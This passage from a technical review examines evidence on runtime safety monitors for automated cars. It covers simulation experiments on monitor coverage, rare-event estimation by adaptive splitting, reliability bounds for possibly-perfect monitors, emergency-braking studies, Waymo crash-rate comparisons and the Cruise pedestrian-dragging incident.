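To measure coverage, the researchers recorded each run without the monitor and then replayed the same actions with it. In the replay, the monitor only logged its alerts until two seconds before the recorded crash, and from then on it could brake. Two seconds was enough for the car to stop from its top speed of 50 km/h. If the monitor had been able to brake from the start, an early false alarm would have slowed the car, which might then never have met the hazard that caused the original crash. A run counted as a successful intervention if the car avoided the collision, and coverage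 was the number of successful interventions divided by the number of crashes without the monitor.

The table shows the results for the lowest traffic level and for the level with twice as many vehicles:

| Controller | Crashes per km alone, low traffic | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | Crashes per km alone, more vehicles | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
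| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.23 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.12 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.20 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.15 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.12 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

In low traffic, the multiplication works well from C1 to C2. The controller's own crash rate fell by almost half, coverage stayed at 76%, and the monitored car also crashed about half as often. The multiplication is inaccurate from C2 to C5. With more vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor but 18% more often with it. In low traffic, C5 alone had 42% fewer crashes than C2, but coverage fell to 57%, below the roughly 59% needed to keep any of that improvement with the monitor.

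Averaged over all four traffic levels, the monitored car had 0.154 crashes per kilometre with C2 and 0.174 with C5. Using the coverage measured on C2 to predict the crash rate with C5 would have given 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The fall in coverage is much too large to be chance, since each figure is based on up to 600 crashes. The increase in crashes with the monitor is less certain. The increases ranged from 4% to 18%, and random variation of about 10% would not be surprising at a single traffic level. But the crash rate rose at all four levels, so the effect is probably real for these two controllers. All five controllers came from one training run, however, and another run might have produced different results.

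#### What the experiment leaves out

Even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 km in low traffic. Training can still remove many simple mistakes from such a controller. In a mature system, the mix of hazards may change much more slowly, or there may already be few left that a simple monitor can catch. Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect exists, so a safety argument can't assume that it doesn't. They do not offer their numbers as estimates for real vehicles. They also did not report which kinds of crash the monitor failed to prevent, so it is hard to guess whether a better lidar program would have stayed effective as the controller improved.

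The simulated monitor could never cause an accident, because its false alarms did not make the car brake. With C5, it raised a false alarm in 0.5% to 0.8% of the safe time steps, or on average once every 13 to 20 seconds at ten steps per second. The definition of a false alarm is strict, since it includes an alert 2.5 seconds before a crash, but this can explain only a small part of the alarms. On a real road, a car that braked hard this often would soon be hit from behind, so the true benefit of such a monitor would be smaller than in the table, and possibly negative.

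Retraining can also make the car less safe if the monitor brakes needlessly. The controller might learn a bold manoeuvre that it can complete safely but that prompts the monitor to brake partway through. The study left this for later research, along with the severity of crashes.

No direct replication appears to have been published. The underlying idea dates back to at least 2010, when Popov and Strigini analysed how a checker's coverage depends on the program it checks. REDriver also provides indirect support. It prevented nearly all traffic-light violations at one simulated junction but few at another, so a different mix of junctions would have produced a different overall coverage with the same software.

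Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. Joint testing is much more work than testing them separately, and the accidents that engineers need to count are very rare in a good car.

### Estimating rare violations by splitting

Simulation makes this joint testing cheaper, but ordinary simulation is still slow for rare events. Estimating a probability p to within about 10% takes roughly 100/p independent runs, or two million runs for a violation that happens once in 20,000.

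Adaptive splitting estimates the probability of such events in stages. Suppose that the margin to the safe distance falls below 10 metres in one merge in ten. Of those merges, one in ten falls below 5 metres, and of those, one in ten falls below zero. The probability of a violation is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. A few hundred runs per stage are enough to estimate each factor, provided that the later stages start from merges that are already fairly dangerous. Multiplying the factors is valid here because they all describe the same car and each applies only to runs that reached the previous stage.

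The method needs a measure of how close an unfinished run is to a violation, and the robustness of a signal temporal logic formula provides one. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, combine the two as follows:

1. Simulate 250 runs with random perception errors and record the robustness at every time step.
2. Sort the runs by their final robustness, discard the 25 safest and set the threshold so that the other 225 lie below it.
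3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving run, up to the moment when the survivor's robustness first fell below the threshold. Simulate the rest of the copy with new random errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero.
5. Multiply 225/250 by itself once for each stage, then by the share of the final runs that violate the rule.

An online monitor keeps the intermediate robustness values, so the program does not have to re-evaluate the formula from the beginning for each copy. Reaching a probability of one in 10,000 takes about 87 stages, which require nearly 2,200 partial runs in addition to the 250 original ones. The same total number of ordinary simulation runs would usually contain no violation.

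Innes and Ramamoorthy tested a simulated car that had to change lanes around an obstacle on a motorway, in runs of four seconds. They used four of the interstate rules that Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues had formalised. For comparison, they calculated reference values from 100,000 ordinary runs. The table gives violations per 10,000 runs, averaged over five repetitions for the two methods on the right:

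| Rule | Reference | Splitting | 250 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 91 | 88 | 120 |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Do not impede traffic | 36 | 47 | 0 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.48 | 3.5 | 0 |

For the first three rules, splitting gave estimates within about a third of the reference values. It overestimated the rarest violation about sevenfold, and its estimates varied widely between repetitions. The reference value for that rule rests on only about five violations, but this uncertainty is too small to explain a sevenfold difference. Two versions of importance sampling, another method that makes errors more common and then corrects for it, gave estimates that were too low by a factor of more than a thousand wherever they found any violations.

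The method reduces computing effort, but the reduction is hard to express as one number. Comparing 250 runs with 100,000 would be wrong because the later stages add partial runs, and Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that they have not yet compared the methods at equal computing effort. The method was also sensitive to how many runs it discarded per stage. With a bad choice, all the remaining runs could have the same robustness, so they could not be ranked by how close they were to a violation. Formulas made up mostly of yes-or-no signals are probably prone to this problem.

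Engineers could assess a monitor by simulating the car with the monitor switched on and using the distance to a collision as the robustness. This would give the accident rate of the whole vehicle, so they would not need a separate coverage figure. The simulation would have to include following traffic to capture crashes caused by needless braking.

No sampling method can find a hazard that the simulator cannot produce. In this experiment, the only random element was a statistical model of a lidar detector's errors, fitted to 65,500 entries from the nuScenes dataset. The other vehicles followed fixed paths from fixed starting positions. If the real detector fails in snow and the model contains no snow, the estimated accident rate will leave out accidents caused by those failures, however many stages the program runs. A very low estimate therefore deserves more suspicion than a moderate one,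 because even a small risk missing from the simulator can exceed it.

### A monitor that may be perfect

An older argument would avoid most of this testing. The driving software is too complex to verify, but a monitor can be small enough to prove correct. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory, recommend keeping machine learning out of the monitor so that engineers can check it with conventional methods and rely less on the rest of the system.

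Littlewood and Rushby (2012) expressed the argument as a calculation in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their work grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler.

As with a camera and a lidar in heavy rain, one cannot simply multiply the two systems' failure rates, because some demands are difficult for both. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by not asking how often the simple system fails. They ask how likely it is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system is imperfect in this sense. The reasoning then has three steps:

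1. If the simple system is perfect, the plant is safe on every demand.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex system does.
3. Whether the simple system has a fault is a fixed fact about its design and does not depend on which demand comes next. Given the two probabilities, "the complex system fails on this demand" and "the simple system is imperfect" are therefore independent.

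So the probability that both fail is at most p_A × p_B. For a monitored vehicle, the corresponding bound is

accident rate ≤ hazard rate × probability that the monitor is imperfect

This looks like the multiplication that failed, but it would still hold after retraining, because a perfect monitor catches every kind of hazard even if their mix changes.

Suppose there are ten hazards per million kilometres and the probability that the monitor is imperfect is one in 1,000. The bound is then 0.01 accidents per million kilometres. This figure averages over a 99.9% chance that the monitor never misses a hazard and a 0.1% chance that it could miss all ten, in every car of the fleet. A regulator may reasonably treat that risk differently from the risk of a monitor that misses one hazard in 1,000.

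#### Shared sensors and false alarms

Littlewood and Rushby add a term for causes that defeat both parts at once:

accident rate ≤ M₁ + hazard rate × probability that the monitor is imperfect

M₁ is the rate of failures due to shared mechanisms, such as sensors that both parts use. If heavy rain blinds both the driving software and the monitor once per million kilometres, the bound in the example rises from 0.01 to 1.01, and making the monitor's code more trustworthy would barely lower it.

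False alarms need a separate calculation because the monitor alone causes them. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if a false alarm can do serious harm, the probability of a fault that causes one may have to be as low as one in a million. For missed hazards, they consider one in a thousand useful and plausible. The requirement for false alarms is easier to relax if the alarm only warns a pilot or eases off an accelerator.

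Even perfect code can achieve little when the requirement is wrong, as an aircraft incident on 12 May 1997 showed. An American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. One of its monitors was designed to reject any roll rate above that threshold as implausible and a sign of a faulty data connection. The monitor worked exactly as specified and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to regain control.

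Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor if the property it checks is a poor indicator of danger. How well a property indicates danger varies between situations, so one has to measure it as a rate rather than treat it as perfect or imperfect. For example, a flawless monitor for the van formula would still report "satisfied" after the car had stopped against the van's bumper. The machine-checked proof of *SENTIL*'s sliding-window method is good evidence for one part of a monitor's code, but not for the formula or the gap measurement.

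#### Can the argument survive the evidence?

A single missed crash disproves the claim that a monitor prevents every crash. The lidar monitor in the CARLA experiment missed at least 24% of the crashes at every stage of training, so its probability of being imperfect is 1. Multiplying the controller's crash rate by this probability gives a bound no better than the crash rate of the controller alone. The monitor did prevent most crashes, but the bound does not reflect this. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, likewise limits the use of this product to cases in which the second system is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

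A narrower claim is more realistic. The lidar algorithm discussed earlier is guaranteed to detect obstacles above a certain height at a given distance, so a monitor built on it might be perfect for tall obstacles straight ahead at moderate speeds. Engineers can then divide the hazards into those within the claim and those outside it, for which they assume no protection at all:

accident rate ≤ M₁ + rate of hazards within the claim × probability that the monitor is imperfect + rate of hazards outside the claim

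In the invented fleet, the claim might cover late braking but not cyclists from the side. If M₁ is negligible and the probability of an imperfect monitor is one in 1,000, the old software has at most 9 × 0.001 + 1, or 1.009 accidents per million kilometres. After the unfortunate retraining, the bound is 2 × 0.001 + 2, or 2.002. In both cases, nearly all the remaining risk comes from accidents with cyclists, because the proof covers late braking.

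A verified monitor is still worth having under these conditions, because engineers no longer need to measure how often it misses the hazards within its claim. They still have to remeasure the hazards outside the claim whenever the driving software changes, and to check that the claim itself still holds. Bloomfield and colleagues list several ways the claim can fail, including sensors that degrade, surroundings that change, and a monitor so sensitive that its interventions make the rest of the system unsafe.

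## Evidence from vehicles on the road

To find out whether a monitor prevents real crashes, one has to compare two groups of vehicles that are alike except for the monitor.

### A trial that would settle the question

A robotaxi company could run such a trial with the cars it already has. Each morning, it randomly chooses the cars in which the monitor may intervene that day. In the other cars, the monitor records what it would have done but has no access to the brakes. The company then compares crashes per million miles in the two groups. It has to include crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, because needless braking would cause those. Engineers could also measure coverage and false alarms on real roads by checking what happened after each alarm in the cars whose monitors could not intervene.

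If the company thinks it wrong to withhold a safety measure, it can switch the monitor on at a few depots at a time, in random order, and compare them with the depots still waiting. Any other software change has to reach both groups at once.

The difficulty is the distance. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

miles = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

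where a and b are the crash rates per mile without and with the monitor. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If that were the rate without the monitor and the monitor halved it, each group would need about 70 million miles. If the monitor prevented only a fifth of these crashes, each group would need about 530 million.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. Six months later, the total was 271.3 million. At that pace, the fleet could finish the smaller trial in under nine months and the larger one in a little over five years. The larger trial is more realistic because many of these crashes begin with another driver's mistake, and a monitor that brakes can do little about a car approaching from behind.

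No temporal-logic monitor in a deployed vehicle appears to have had a trial of this kind, although a company may have run one privately. The published road tests measured other things. *SENTIL*'s two-hour drive tested computing speed, and Lin and colleagues showed that a real car could follow their repaired plans. Yu and colleagues checked recorded traffic, which a monitor cannot affect.

### Twenty cars and virtual traffic

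The largest field test of a legal monitor took place at a national automated-driving competition in China. Jian, Yu and colleagues put a monitor in the boot of each competing car (*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Twenty driving systems from research institutions took part. The cars drove on real roads, but the other traffic was simulated. A computer inserted road users into the scene and triggered their movements as the car approached.

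The 15 urban scenarios combined road markings with vehicles whose behavior was likely to provoke a violation. The designers based the scenarios on situations in which human drivers often break the law.

The monitor used requirements that a small language model derived from Chinese traffic law, not temporal logic, because Jian and colleagues consider hand-written formulas too laborious to maintain. They divided the law into 310 provisions and labelled each with the conditions under which it applies, such as "T-intersection". When all of a provision's labels match the current scene, the model turns its text into things the car must and must not do. On a separate benchmark, these requirements scored 0.73 and 0.77 for word overlap with ones written by people, where 1 is a perfect match. The best alternative method scored 0.36 and 0.39. Word overlap is a crude measure of legal accuracy, since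 leaving out one "not" barely changes the score.

The monitor found two main kinds of violation:

| Violation | Share of the 20 systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to yield properly | more than half | emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, pedestrians at marked crossings |
| Illegal manoeuvres across lane markings | 85% | crossing double solid yellow lines, changing lanes across a solid white line, straddling a dashed line |

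These are shares of systems, not of manoeuvres. If a system had a 12% chance of crossing a line illegally in each of the 15 scenarios, it would have an 85% chance of doing so at least once. The result is therefore compatible with cars that stay within the markings most of the time. The scenarios were also chosen to be difficult, so the shares are weak evidence about ordinary driving.

Jian and colleagues suspect that many of the systems treat road users only as objects to avoid and do not account for who has priority. This is plausible, but the monitor tracked only the cars' movements. A system that included the priority rule but misestimated the other vehicle's speed would have produced the same violation.

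Experts confirmed all of the monitor's results, which is stronger evidence of correct detection than exists for most monitors. However, Jian and colleagues do not report how many violations the monitor missed. The monitor received the trajectories of virtual vehicles directly, without having to detect real vehicles with a camera, and it only kept a record. The trial supports the claim that such a monitor can detect illegal driving when it has good data, but provides no evidence about crashes.

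### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a simple monitor that can intervene, and millions of cars have it. It uses radar or cameras to monitor the road ahead and brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. Because many cars of the same period lack AEB, researchers can compare cars with and without it.

The largest recent study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA. PARTS linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

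The researchers did not know how far each car had driven, so they estimated exposure from the crashes themselves. They assumed that AEB does not affect how often somebody else hits the car from behind. Those crashes then stand in for distance driven:

reduction = 1 − (S₁ / C₁) / (S₀ / C₀)

S is the number of crashes in which the car ran into a vehicle ahead, and C is the number in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. The subscript 1 marks cars with AEB and 0 marks cars without it. The full calculation also adjusts for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other factors.

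| Crashes | Estimated reduction with AEB |
|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead, all severities | 49.1% |
| The same, with moderate or worse injury | 55.3% |
| The same, with fatal or serious injury | 41.8% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, with any injury (AEB that detects pedestrians) | 8.5% |

The estimated benefit for crashes into the vehicle ahead is precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.2% to 46.9% even for fatal and serious crashes. The benefit for pedestrians is much smaller, and there are too few data to establish any benefit for the most serious pedestrian crashes. A monitor can evidently be very good at handling one kind of hazard and poor at handling another in the same car.

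No data were available on whether AEB was switched on at the time. If some drivers had turned it off, a working system probably does better than these figures suggest.

#### A blind spot for false alarms

The control crashes are the kind that needless braking would cause. Suppose 1,000 cars without AEB run into other cars 100 times and are hit from behind 100 times. With AEB, the same cars run into others only 50 times, but false alarms raise the number of hits from behind to 110. The formula then gives a reduction of 1 − (50/110) / (100/100), or 55%, so the false alarms raise the estimate above the true 50%.

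PARTS justifies its choice of control crash by citing other evaluations that used actual mileage and supported that choice. Large effects of this kind are therefore unlikely, but the method cannot measure small ones. CarExpert, an Australian car site, mentions reports of "phantom" braking in some models but gives no rate. The rate of false activations per million miles, along with the crashes that followed, would be far more useful for judging a monitor that intervenes.

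Comparing insurance claims avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on a control crash. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that cars with AEB alone had 13% fewer property-damage claims in a study by the Highway Loss Data Institute. The study covered Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). This reduction is much smaller than 49% mainly because claims also cover crashes that braking for the vehicle ahead cannot prevent.

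#### Cut-ins in Germany

Automotive Fleet's *Study Underscores Merits of Automatic Braking Tech* (2015) describes a comparison in Australia and five European countries that found 38% fewer rear-end crashes with early automatic braking systems, which worked at up to 19 mph.

A newer German study gives weaker evidence on the size of the effect but more information about merging vehicles. *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), by UDV, the accident researchers of the German insurance association, examines 3,027 accidents from 2011 to 2022, each with an injury and at least €15,000 in damage. Every car had AEB in 160 accidents, and none did in 2,562. Collisions with a vehicle moving ahead or waiting made up about a quarter of the accidents without AEB and 12.5% of those with it.

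Among rear-end collisions between two vehicles, the share of standard cases fell from 59% to 46%, but the change was not statistically significant. The share of cut-ins rose from 9% to 20%. These shares do not show how many accidents AEB prevented. UDV attributes the rise in cut-ins to the sensors' limited view to the side and the short distance left for braking, and it recommends better detection of vehicles that cut in.

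If AEB halved the standard cases and did nothing about the others, the share of cut-ins would rise from 9% to about 13% without any additional accidents, which explains part of the increase. That would be about five of the 41 collisions with AEB. The observed 20% is about eight, and the difference could easily be chance. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that AEB makes cut-ins worse, but it also shows no sign of a benefit in the situation that the van formula describes.

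The German cars with AEB were also newer on average and more often had other safety systems, so it is harder to attribute every difference between the groups to AEB.

#### What carries over to automated cars

Unlike a temporal-logic monitor on an automated car, automatic emergency braking supervises a human driver, and it usually triggers at a simple threshold, such as a minimum time to collision, rather than checking a formula about what must happen over several seconds.

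The change from a human driver to an ADS matters more. People often run into the vehicle ahead because they were looking elsewhere, when a radar can still detect that vehicle. An ADS is not distracted in this way, and its remaining errors may come from the same object list that the monitor reads. Coverage depends on the mix of hazards, so the 49% figure is not a valid estimate for a monitor on an ADS. The studies do show that automatic intervention can prevent a large share of one common type of crash in ordinary traffic, despite some false alarms.

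### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Researchers can compare fleets of driverless cars with human drivers. They mainly study Waymo because it is the only operator that publishes its mileage in enough detail.

The most useful outside study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 incidents met this standard, even with the doubtful cases included.

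Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, also excluding freeways, had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. By city, it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes.

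Waymo's own comparison covers the full 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about three instead of 58).

#### How much depends on the benchmark

The two comparisons use very different human drivers, most visibly in San Francisco:

| Injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | Waymo cars | Human benchmark | Reduction |
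|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, to 2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's benchmark for human injury crashes is more than five times as high as the one Teoh and colleagues used. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, which raises its benchmark by a factor of about 1.5. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes per mile. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including quieter places. Waymo's approach is better suited to estimating what would have happened if people had driven the same miles, but it relies on more modelling. The conclusion that these cars have fewer injury crashes than average human drivers is sound because it holds with either benchmark.

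An average human driver is a modest standard, because the human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than those cars, compared with 88% and 92% fewer than all drivers.

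About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, which also complicates the comparison because fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human-driven crashes above a certain severity. Injuries occurred in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones, but the driverless share rises to 44% when only occupied cars are counted. Because this is a gap in severity once a crash has happened, the correction cannot simply be applied to Waymo's 82%.

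Jang compared types of crash instead of crash rates, so the study needed no mileage data and could include every operator. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. When the dominant operator was excluded, the figure for driverless cars was 14 per 100, with a wide margin of error.

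Operators write the crash descriptions themselves. In the same study, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but a language model using the descriptions identified the car as the striking party in only seven of them. People reading the same texts may do better, but any study based on them reflects some of the operator's point of view.

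The results apply only to the places and conditions in which the cars drove. The roads were urban and pre-mapped (Quartz, 2026). According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the federal reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring if fleets expand greatly. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report mileage by month, place and mode of operation.

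### Why the monitor's share stays hidden

Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles is the result of its sensors, driving software, maps, choice of roads, remote staff and onboard checks together. All the cars have the onboard checks, so there is no group without them. Very different monitors would fit the same figure:

| Invented crash rate with the monitor off | Effect of the monitor | Crash rate with it on |
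|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | prevents 68% of crashes | 1.28 |
| 1.50 | prevents 15% | 1.28 |
| 1.20 | adds 7% through needless braking | 1.28 |

The types of crash are only weak evidence of how much the monitor contributes to safety. In the IIHS study, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. A good planner would produce this result, but so would a poor planner with an excellent emergency brake. Other vehicles ran into Waymo cars from behind 40% less often, although the margin of error just includes no difference. The cars are therefore unlikely to brake needlessly so often that they get hit from behind more than human drivers do, but they might get hit even less often without the monitor.

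Subtracting the known effect of AEB would not help either, because that effect was measured on human drivers, and nobody knows how many of their typical mistakes Waymo's planner would make. Waymo could answer the question with the trial described above, or at least publish how often its validation layer overrides the planner and what would have happened otherwise in simulation.

### When the fallback does the harm

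An intervention can also injure someone, as happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise's recall report of November 2023 explains the second movement. The car's collision-detection software registered an impact but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The car was designed to clear the lane after a side impact instead of staying where it was, so it moved again. Cruise changed the software so that the car would remain stationary in a similar case.

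The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash on Cruise's behalf, with the engineering consultancy Exponent. Their January 2024 report concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. It also criticised how Cruise dealt with the authorities. Employees knew about the dragging when they met regulators the day after the crash, but did not clearly point it out.

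A simpler requirement could have prevented the dragging:

G( collision → (stationary W a person clears the car to move) )

W is the same weak until operator as in the school-bus formula. This formula depends only on whether there was a collision, which the car had detected, and not on the kind of collision. A car following it would block a lane after every scraped bumper until somebody had looked at the cameras. Stopping unnecessarily is clearly better than driving on when a pedestrian may be under the car, but the person who clears the car to move must also be able to see the pedestrian.

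One well-recorded crash was more informative about this fault than any count, and even a good fleet average would have revealed little. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they lacked mileage data.

Regulators now also examine what automated cars do after a collision. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January. Waymo reported minor injuries. The agency is examining whether the car drove cautiously enough for a school area at drop-off time and what it did after the collision.

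### What each source supports

A monitor can be valuable because it detects faults, because it prevents harm at once, or because engineers use its records to improve later versions. Road evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others:

| Evidence | Detection | Prevention | Better later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SENTIL*'s road trial | Weak: no published count of confirmed violations | None | None |
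| Jian and colleagues, 20 cars | Good for reported violations; misses unknown | None | None |
| PARTS, AEB | Not measured separately | Strong for running into the vehicle ahead, weak for pedestrians | Moderate |
| UDV, AEB | Not measured separately | Weak | None |
| Teoh and colleagues and Waymo | None | Strong for the whole vehicle, none for its monitor | Weak |
| Cruise filings and investigation | One documented failure | One documented case of harm | Repair described, no road results |

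The last column has the least evidence to support it. In the PARTS data, AEB prevented 45.5% of crashes into the vehicle ahead for model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6% for 2021 to 2023, a statistically significant improvement. Better sensors may explain this improvement just as well as lessons from recorded failures do.

Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS figures fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while the human rate hardly changed. The rate fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, so a shift towards easier cities does not fully explain the drop. But there were only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The figures also do not show which software changes came from monitoring. The school-bus recall is a documented case of monitoring leading to a software change, but the evidence on whether that change worked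 is mixed. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, so its repair was never tested in driverless operation.
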